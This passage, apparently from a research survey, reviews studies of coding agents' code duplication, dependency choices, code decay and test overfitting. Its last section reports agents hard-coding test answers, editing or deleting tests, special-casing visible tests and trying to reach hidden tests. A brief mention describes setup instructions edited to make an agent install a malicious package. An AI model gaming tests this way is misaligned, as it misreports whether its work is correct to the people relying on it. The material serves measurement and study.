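| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
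| GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 30.4% | 69.3% |

Switching to mini-SWE-agent changed a model's reuse rates by at most 7 points. The model that reused the most also passed the most tests, but this doesn't show that reuse makes code more correct in general. GPT-5.6 Sol was told to write tasks that depend on the library's undocumented internal conventions, so calling the right internal function was often the easiest way to get the right answer.

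It's also unclear how high a reuse rate should be. The rate is measured against a solution written by a model that was told to call particular functions, and a good programmer might solve the task without some of them. Ma and colleagues report no results for human developers.

### Telling the agent what it has already written

In the main experiment, each request after the first included a note listing the agent's earlier functions, with their inputs, outputs and behaviour. Ma and colleagues then varied this note, using Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. In one version they removed it, and in another they replaced it with the complete source code of the agent's earlier files. The files stayed in the project throughout, so the agent could always open them.

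| | No note | List of interfaces | Full source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own functions called | 30.0% | 67.8% | 29.2% |
| Repository targets read | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| Repository targets called, fifth request | 61.4% | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| Duplicated chains by the fifth request | 89.3% | 69.3% | 94.7% |
| Requests with all tests passed | 30.4% | 30.4% | 27.7% |

The list of interfaces more than doubled reuse of the agent's own functions. The full source, which contains everything in the list, did not increase reuse. Agents may reuse code when they have a short overview and rewrite it when they have the details.

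However, the note with the interfaces also said "You are encouraged to reuse their public interfaces", and the note with the source code did not. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't fully separate the effect of the list of interfaces from the effect of the encouragement. All three versions included a general instruction to find and reuse existing modules where that makes sense, so the version with the source code still encouraged reuse, but only in general terms. Adding the missing sentence to that version would show how much of the gain comes from the list. The experiment does show that giving this model the code isn't enough to make it reuse the code.

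One drawback of the list was that the agent opened only 13.5 files per request, compared with 27.7 without a note, and called fewer functions from the original repository. The list also became less effective over time. Reuse of the agent's own functions fell from 82.9% on the second request to 58.9% on the fifth, when the list had grown from about three functions to about twelve. Without a note, reuse was low from the start and changed little over the same requests, from 34.2% to 32.1%. For this model at least, the decline in the main results seems to reflect the list's fading effect more than any worsening of the agent.

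### Duplicates in real pull requests

Earlier work measured reuse on single functions. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) describes *RepoExec*, a test set that measures the "dependency invocation rate", the share of the supplied functions and other code that a model uses in its answer. Because the model is given the relevant code, the rate doesn't measure whether it would have found that code itself.

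In real projects there is no reference solution written for the purpose, so duplicates are harder to identify. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for them in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. A pull request is a proposal to merge a patch into a project. They used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers, such that functions with similar purposes get similar vectors. For every new function $f$ in a pull request, they found the most similar existing function $g$, and they scored the pull request by its closest match:

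$$\text{redundancy} = \max_{f \in \text{new}} \; \max_{g \in \text{existing}} \cos(\mathbf{v}(f), \mathbf{v}(g))$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A pull request with two new functions whose closest matches have similarities of 0.2 and 0.7 gets a score of 0.7. Before scoring, Huang and colleagues removed functions that a developer or agent had only moved or renamed.

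The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Across a wider set of Python projects, agents added 23.8 lines per changed file and people added 23.0, so patch size would not have revealed the difference.

This is weaker evidence of duplication than the ratio of nearly two to one suggests. The score measures resemblance, and two functions can resemble each other while doing different jobs. Because the score is a maximum, a pull request with ten new functions has more chances of a high score than one with a single new function. The formula gives no value when a pull request adds no functions. If those cases were counted as zeros, the gap could partly reflect agents adding functions more often. The agents and the people also worked on different tasks.

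Huang and colleagues also classified the emotions in review comments on the wider set. Comments on the agents' code contained less anger and disgust than comments on human code, which they take as a sign that reviewers overlook the duplication. But reviewers may notice duplication and still comment politely, so this difference doesn't establish whether they catch it.

### Do agents rewrite outside libraries?

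An agent can also recreate code that already exists outside the project. A library is a package of ready-made code. Some libraries come with the programming language, and others have to be installed. An installed library that a project relies on is called a dependency, and the project normally lists its dependencies in a file.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, on GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The study counted new import statements, which make a library available in a file, and new entries in the projects' dependency lists.

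| Language | Pull requests | Import any library | Import an installed library | Add a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 37.2% | 6.1% |
| All | 26,760 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 1.3% |

In the last column, a pull request that corrects a spelling mistake and one that contains a home-made date parser both count as adding no dependency, so the column can't show whether agents would rather write code themselves than install it. An agent also adds no import statement when it calls a library that the file already imports. Measuring how often agents reinvent libraries would require knowing how many of these tasks a library could have solved. Twist and Zhang note that there is no established baseline for how often programmers should use libraries,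 and they leave to future work whether agents "quietly reimplement functionality".

Even the 1.3% is uncertain. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same collection of pull requests and found 53,277 dependency changes by agents, 45% of them additions. That is about 24,000 new dependencies, compared with the 2,128 that Twist and Zhang found. Singla and colleagues covered more pull requests (33,596) and more package systems, but this seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference, so the two studies probably also differ in how they recognise a new dependency.

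The closest thing to a direct measurement is *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), a study from Amplifying, a firm that sells research on which products coding agents choose to the companies that make those products. The researchers gave three Claude models open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four small starter projects. Of the 2,073 answers with an identifiable choice, 252 (12%) were custom code instead of an existing tool. Claude Code itself classified the answers. When the researchers checked 50 of the custom answers by hand, about 80% really were built from scratch.

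A later edition, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, repeated the requests with newer models. The share of custom code was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.7% for Opus 4.6, 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The share for caching (keeping results in memory to avoid computing them again) rose from zero for Sonnet 4.5 to 57% for Fable 5.

Much of this custom code may be the simpler choice. When asked to add caching to a small Python service, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate database program that someone has to install and run. Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the service, explained that this suits a program running as a single process, and suggested switching to Redis if the service grows. In another project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because the hosted alternative needed an account that only a person could open. Many of the "tools" in this study are paid services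 of this kind, and writing code instead of paying for a service is not the same as rewriting a library function.

There is also evidence that models often use existing libraries, sometimes unnecessarily. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that when six language models wrote Python without an agent's tools, between 51.9% and 58.6% of their imports were libraries that have to be installed. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment in which eight models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases.

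Lulla and Zhang also write that no controlled experiment has examined what determines whether an agent writes its own code or installs a library, and they have registered a plan for one. In each task, the agent will at some point need exactly what a well-known library offers, but the request won't mention the library. For example, a web server has to interpret incoming requests, and the agent can either install a package that does this or write the code itself. Counting the choices at such points would supply the denominator that the pull request figures lack.

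### The case against adding a dependency

It isn't always a fault for agents to write code they could install instead. Lulla and Zhang point out that every dependency has a licence to comply with, gives attackers another way in, and has to be kept up to date. An agent may also add a dependency without mentioning it in its reply to the user.

Agents are somewhat careless about which package versions they choose. Singla and colleagues checked the packages that agents and people had added or updated against a database of security flaws. Agents chose a version with an already public flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A repaired version was available for 87% of the agents' bad choices, so agents could have avoided most of them without giving up the library. But in 37% of cases the repair required moving to a new major version, which can break existing code, compared with 13%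 for people. The two groups may have had different kinds of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

*YUL* (2026), which proposes a tool for blocking outdated packages, reports that agents declared an outdated dependency in 29% of runs with Claude Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. It also describes an attack in which Bagmar and Saraf edited a project's setup instructions so that a coding agent would install a malicious package with a misspelled name.

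Writing a replacement has also become easier. Ding (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, used language models to rewrite popular Python libraries as single files that depend only on Python's standard library. Each rewrite had to match the original's interface and pass tests comparing its results with the original's. In several categories, the rewrites ran 5 to 115 times faster because they left out layers of the original design. They did badly where the originals rely on compiled C code, as in image processing and low-level cryptography.

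These replacements were deliberate and were checked against the original. An agent that writes its own date parser in the middle of another task usually does not compare it with an existing library, and the project then has to maintain the parser without the library's future corrections. The risk is greater for security code. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark in which an agent that has to verify a digital signature fails if it writes the cryptography itself. In another of their tasks, the project already has a suitable date library, and the agent fails if it installs a second one or writes its own.

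Calling a function that the project already contains adds no new licence, supplier or update schedule, so it is safer to encourage than using libraries in general. If a training reward for reuse also counted newly installed packages, it could teach an agent to add dependencies it doesn't need.

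## How excess code accumulates and what it costs

A needless check or duplicate helper causes almost no trouble at first, but it adds work later, when a person reviews the patch or when somebody, often another agent, changes the program again. Most benchmarks end with the first patch, so they can't measure this extra work.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 36 programs in three to eight steps each, 196 steps in all. At every step, the agent gets a description of new behaviour and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation. The description covers only what the program does from the outside, such as its commands and output, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and build on it in later steps. The agent never sees the tests, which at each step include all those from earlier steps.

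One of the programs searches source code. In the first step, it looks for exact text and regular expression matches in Python files. The second step adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the code in the first step will have to rework that logic in the second step and again in the fifth.

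### Verbosity and erosion

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines}}{\text{all lines}}$$

The verbosity measure uses 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, such as variables used only once and needless checks for empty lists. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that match a rule, are duplicates, or both. If 30 lines of a 200-line program match a rule and 50 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

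Erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, an older relative of cognitive complexity that starts at 1 for each function and adds 1 for every branch or loop, however deeply nested. Each function $f$ gets a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{complexity}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

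$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 13 and two of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The masses are 130, 20 and 20, so erosion is 130/170, or 0.76. If the agent splits the large function into four small ones with a complexity of 4 each, erosion falls to zero, although the program does the same thing. Both measures indicate how hard the code is likely to be to work with. They don't show that a line is unnecessary in the sense used in earlier sections, that removing it changes nothing.

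### What happens over the steps

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96% between the first and last steps, while the density of wasteful patterns increased by only 0.3%. This fits with RepoReuse, where about half of all chains contained a rewritten function by the fifth request.

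In a program called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 let a single function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the options that a user types after the command. By the last step, the agent had thrown the library out and was reading seven options by hand, each with a pair of branches like this:

```python
elif tok == "--role":
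    role = argv[i + 1]; i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--role="):
    role = tok[len("--role="):]; i += 1
```

The first branch handles `--role admin` and the second handles `--role=admin`. A helper function of a few lines could have replaced all seven pairs of branches.

None of the 15 models completed any program without failing a test along the way. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test on 14.8% of the steps. Some of the untidy code may therefore come from features the agents tried to add but never got working.

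### Comparison with human projects

Code that people maintain also gets worse over time, so Orlanski and colleagues applied both measures to 473 open-source Python projects. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
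| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in verbosity per step or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Only 18 of the 473 projects are more verbose than the average agent program. The measure is somewhat biased against agents, because Orlanski and colleagues based many of their rules on wasteful code they had seen agents write. Verbosity can also be deliberate. The popular machine-learning library Transformers scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because its developers keep a separate copy of similar code for each type of model.

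The difference in speed is harder to interpret because the rates in the last two rows have different units. Agent rates are per step, and each step adds a whole feature to a young program. Human rates are per interval between sampled commits, which could be a day's work or a year's. The human projects are also so large that a hundred bad lines barely change their averages. Verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in agent runs, so only the erosion figures suggest that agents' code decays more consistently.

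The models also differ widely. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.49 for erosion and 0.32 for verbosity, much closer to the human figures than Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 0.76 and 0.48.

### Instructions to write cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that told the agent to avoid unusual defensive checks, single-use variables, trivial wrappers and overgrown functions. They tried it on three OpenAI models over the full set of programs:

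| Model | Instructions | Steps with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | cleaner code | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | cleaner code | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | cleaner code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

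The code was much cleaner on average, but in most cases it started cleaner and then decayed at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first step and the last. A second prompt, which asked the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards, had similar but smaller effects. The drop in passed steps for GPT-5.5 was 11 of 196, from a single run with each prompt, so it may be partly chance.

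### Patches in longer projects

The programs in SlopCodeBench are written from scratch. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) took 112 long tasks from university programming courses, research code and the histories of open-source projects, and divided them into more than 5,300 units, each with its own tests and a reference patch. On the units that the agents completed, their patches ranged from 1.58 times the length of the reference with Claude Code to 2.54 times with mini-swe-agent.

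Li and colleagues attribute the extra lines to long comments, restyled code and the rewriting of existing blocks by agents with incomplete knowledge of the repository, but they don't measure how much each contributes. The gap between harnesses may also be smaller than it looks. The simpler harnesses completed fewer tasks, and if those were mostly easy units, which tend to have short reference patches, a few extra lines would produce a high ratio. The data show bloat in long projects but not whether it gets worse, because Li and colleagues report one average for each harness rather than separate figures for early and late units.

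### Projects that adopted Cursor

In real projects, unlike in benchmarks, people can review an agent's code and clean it up. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to 806 open-source projects after they began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study dated each project's adoption of Cursor to when a Cursor settings file first appeared in it, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025.

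A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because growing projects become more complex anyway. He and colleagues therefore chose 1,380 similar projects without such a file, matching them on programming language, age and recent activity. They used the months without Cursor, from both groups, to predict how each adopting project would have developed, and compared the prediction with what happened:

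$$\text{effect} = \text{mean}\left(\ln y_{it} - \ln \hat{y}_{it}\right)$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the actual value for project $i$ in month $t$ after adoption, and $\hat{y}_{it}$ is the predicted value without Cursor. Suppose a project's complexity rises from 1,000 to 1,600, and the predicted value was 1,130. The ratio is 1,600/1,130, or about 1.42, so the estimated effect is a 42% increase, even though complexity rose by 60%.

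| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | no |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | yes |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | yes |
| Cognitive complexity of the whole project | +41.6% | yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | no |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. The extra complexity remained, as did the extra static-analysis warnings, which are possible bugs, security flaws and maintenance problems that a program finds by inspecting code without running it.

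Much of the extra complexity comes from the projects getting larger, which isn't a fault if the new code does something useful. In a second analysis, He and colleagues accounted more closely for size and for each project's complexity in the previous month. They found that Cursor increased complexity by 9%, while its effect on warnings was indistinguishable from zero. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the 41.6%, because it measures the change given the project's complexity a month earlier. These results suggest that the code written with Cursor was more complex for its size, whereas warnings increased mainly because there was more code.

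He and colleagues found no clear rise in duplication, which seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench. But their tool would miss most small rewritten helpers, because it usually counts a passage as duplicated only if it repeats at least ten statements or 100 tokens.

The evidence suggests that Cursor caused the changes, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the findings concern the models of 2024 and 2025. Before adoption, the two groups developed in parallel, which makes the comparison more credible. The effects on quality were also stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings had written at least 80% of the commits. However, projects were not randomly assigned to use Cursor. A developer may install it because a big new feature is due, and that feature would add complexity with or without an agent. Matching on past activity can't rule this out. A settings file also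 doesn't show how much anyone used the agent, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

### Which patches maintainers would merge

A patch that a maintainer sends back creates more work right away. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed the pull requests and decided which they would merge, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

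They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and would have merged only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with mergeable patches on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models solved 24 percentage points fewer of the tasks by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests.

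The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. METR counts both verbose code and departures from the project's conventions as low quality, and gives no separate figure for verbosity. If a verbose patch also had a serious bug, the bug was presumably recorded as the main reason. The share of rejections due to excess code is therefore unknown. METR also told the maintainers to ignore leftover debugging files in the first few patches and deleted such files from the later ones, so this kind of excess didn't count against the agents.

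Claude Opus 4 produced hardly more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone rather than failed tests. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and it made some of the largest unnecessary edits in the repair tests by Zhu and colleagues.

The agents had one attempt, so a rejection here doesn't mean the work was wasted. In practice, a developer would pass on the maintainer's comments and ask for a revision, though each revision requires another review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

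### If code is cheap to write

A serious objection to worrying about excess code is that an agent can write in minutes what used to take a programmer a day. A team could leave bloated code alone for as long as it works, then have an agent rewrite it from scratch when it becomes hard to work with. Ding's single-file rewrites of popular Python libraries, mentioned in the previous section, show that this is possible in some cases.

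However, Ding could check each rewrite against the original library. Most projects have only their tests, which leave a lot of behaviour unchecked, as Goel and colleagues found when they removed code that no test required. A rewritten module could pass the tests but still differ from the old one in many ways, and users who relied on the old behaviour would discover the differences. The agents in SlopCodeBench could start again at any step, but they mostly built on their existing code. The lines they changed in a step fell from 97% of the program's length early on to 30% near the end.

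Review is also still slow even when agents write code quickly. The three developers in the study by Zhu and colleagues nearly always found the smaller of two working repairs easier to review, but that is a preference, not a measurement of time. METR asked its maintainers how long each review took but did not report the answers, so how much time excess code adds remains unknown. Teams that let agents review agents' code would avoid this extra work, but nobody on the team would know the code.

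The best evidence of the effect on later edits comes from He and colleagues, who tested whether a project's complexity in one month predicts its output in the next. They estimate a coefficient of −0.718. If both quantities are in logarithms, as in their main analysis, doubling complexity goes with about 39% fewer added lines the following month (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). Their text gives a drop of 64.5%, which doesn't follow from the coefficient on this reading. By the same calculation, the 41.6% rise in complexity after adopting Cursor would reduce output by about 22%. That is too little to explain why the gain in speed vanished, and He and colleagues suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Lines added are also an odd measure of output, because a developer who replaces 200 bloated lines with 40 good ones appears less productive than one who adds another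 200.

The cost to the next agent is the easiest to measure, because it appears on the bill. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a step more than doubled between the first and the last. Orlanski and colleagues also correlated several properties of the code with what happened at the next step:

| Property of the current code | Correlation with the next step's pass rate | Correlation with the next step's cost |
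|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |

A program's size predicts the cost of the next request much better than its tidiness does. That makes sense, since every token an agent reads is billed. But larger programs also tend to have more demanding features, and the line count includes useful code along with the excess. Isolating the cost of the excess would require giving agents the same request on a lean and a padded version of the same program.

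The trial of cleaner-code instructions comes closest to such a test, and its results favour the objection. With the instructions, all three models wrote less verbose and less eroded code, but their steps cost more and they passed no more of them. Part of the added cost probably came from keeping the code clean, and eight steps may be too few for that work to save money. The sums are also small. With the plain prompt, a GPT-5.5 step cost $1.51 on average, so even doubling that would cost less than a few minutes of a programmer's time.

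The objection is therefore strongest for small, thoroughly tested programs that only agents read and change. It is weaker for shared projects like those in METR's study, where a maintainer has to understand each patch before accepting it, and making code easier to write mainly gives maintainers more patches to read.

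## Code fitted to the tests instead of the problem

Special-casing the test inputs makes a program wrong on untested inputs, whereas needless checks and duplicate helpers can leave it correct. A pass/fail reward depends only on the tested inputs, so a program that gets every other input wrong can receive the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The tests try 2023, 2024 and 1900, of which only 2024 is a leap year. All of these versions pass:

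```python
def hard_coded(year):
    return year == 2024

def patched_up(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900

def incomplete(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

The first version stores the answer. The second started as "divisible by 4" and gained an exception when the test for 1900 failed. The third is a sincere attempt by someone who forgot the rule about 400. Here is how they do on other years:

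| Year | Leap year? | `hard_coded` | `patched_up` | `incomplete` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | yes | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2028 | yes | wrong | right | right |
| 2100 | no | right | wrong | right |

The sincere attempt would fail an extra test for 2000, while the patched-up one would pass. So failing a hidden test proves that code is wrong, but not that the agent fitted it to the visible tests.

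Exceptions like the one for 1900 can pile up. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an account on New York University's computer science site, describes writing a parser, a program that analyses the structure of other code, mostly with Claude Code. The agent used regular expressions to decide whether a word named a variable, a theorem or a definition. When these weren't enough, it added rules of thumb, such as treating any word with fewer than three characters as a variable. If the request included one example, the agent tended to write code for that example. Sometimes it identified the root cause of a bug but said that fixing it was a lot of work and chose a simpler fix further along. Yet it could efficiently implement a better method once the writer had outlined one. This is one person's report on one project, but it suggests that agents may write narrow code even when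 they can write the general version.

### Patches that pass and still behave differently

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an early estimate of how many passing patches are wrong. It covers 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

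They then had a language model write new tests that only one of the two patches, the developer's or the agent's, would pass. These tests exposed a difference in 29.6% of the patches. One of these patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false errors but also let through coordinates that really were imaginary.

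A patch can differ from the developers' and still be right. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, though the true share could be much higher because two thirds of the sample was undecided. Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, as in SymPy. Only six were partial fixes that failed on some of the inputs in the bug report.

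### How often agents exploit the tests they can see

SWE-bench hides its tests, so an agent can't copy answers from them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems with most of the tests in a file that the agent could read and edit. Language models and human reviewers then classified the finished programs. These are the main results for the 145 problems with a clear description and sound tests:

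| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Sincere but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Narrow heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |

A typical heuristic solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic programs, 24 failed even the visible tests, which makes many of them look like last resorts rather than successful tricks. In the remaining Gemini cases, the agent altered or deleted the test files, mostly after it had already written a correct program.

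The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference from the clear problems is large. If no program that solves the stated problem can pass a test, an agent can pass it only by cheating. OpenAI found faulty tests like these in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark.

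*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat to pass tests that conflict with the task description. It uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a set of contest problems, and either changes the expected result in one test or adds a second test that contradicts the first. Agents were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any faulty test, so an agent that passed must have cheated. With one changed result, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the contest problems. With contradictory tests in SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

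The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models mostly special-cased when one expected result was wrong, and used a wider mix of methods when tests contradicted each other. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. None of these figures estimate how often models cheat in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

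More recent models still exploit tests, enough to make some measurements unusable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
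|---|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, but it doesn't publish the rate. Its definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies, including attempts to access hidden tests or answers. It is unknown how much of the detected cheating was special-casing.

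Training on a task that rewards cheating can also make special-casing more common on other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small models on solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, about 1.2% of which cheated. It then applied reinforcement learning to the same puzzle, where a model could earn the reward by tampering with the problem or its test. The models were then given short Python problems with up to three visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share with copied test values or other fixed answers rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, even though the puzzle had taught it a different way to cheat, overriding a test. A language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

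### Larger programs

Contest problems fit into one file, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 whole programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features in ways the program's description requires. Nearly all the agents' programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

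The gap was larger for bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", a name that overstates how much of it is cheating. When they inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features that worked on their own failed when combined. One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, with no shared record of which columns existed, so a query that needed all three failed. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were due to lack of skill.

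One exception was an agent asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. It submitted a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The selection software compared candidates only on the visible tests, so it kept the table. A penalty on size would not have changed that choice, because the table was 2,900 lines long and the compiler was 7,900.

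### Too general and too narrow at once

A pass/fail reward permits both special-casing and needless code, which seem to be opposite faults, because it ignores untested inputs. It doesn't penalize an agent for adding code for cases that never occur or for leaving out code for untested cases that do. Additions seem to be more common than omissions in repositories. In the 77 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected, an extra change caused the difference in behaviour in 21 cases and a missing change in 4. The unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues found in newer patches also usually changed behaviour.

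A patch can have both faults. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, had language models write a test from each bug report and revise their patches until they passed it. One report said that Django's administration pages displayed JSON data, a common text format, with single quotes instead of double ones. The model's first patch failed the generated test. Its revision passed:

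```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

`json.dumps` converts a value to JSON text. If that fails, the model's code displays the placeholder for an empty field. The generated test used only one ordinary value, so the code could have passed without this fallback. The developers' tests, which the model couldn't see, included a value that can't be converted and required the page to show it anyway, but the fallback hides it.

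### Better tests

In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to nearly zero, and most of the few remaining passes came from code that the agent had made general enough to satisfy unexpected tests. But agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because they could no longer check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance and prevented tampering, although agents could still special-case the tests by copying the expected results into their code.

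Hiding tests helps less when the tests are imperfect. Among patches that passed a model-written test on the first attempt, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the real tests. Ahmed and colleagues then had Claude revise the patches that had failed the model-written test. With that test visible, 22 revised patches passed it, but 14 of those failed the real tests. With it hidden, 18 passed it, but 13 of those failed the real tests. The samples are small, but there is no sign that hiding the test made the revisions more reliable.

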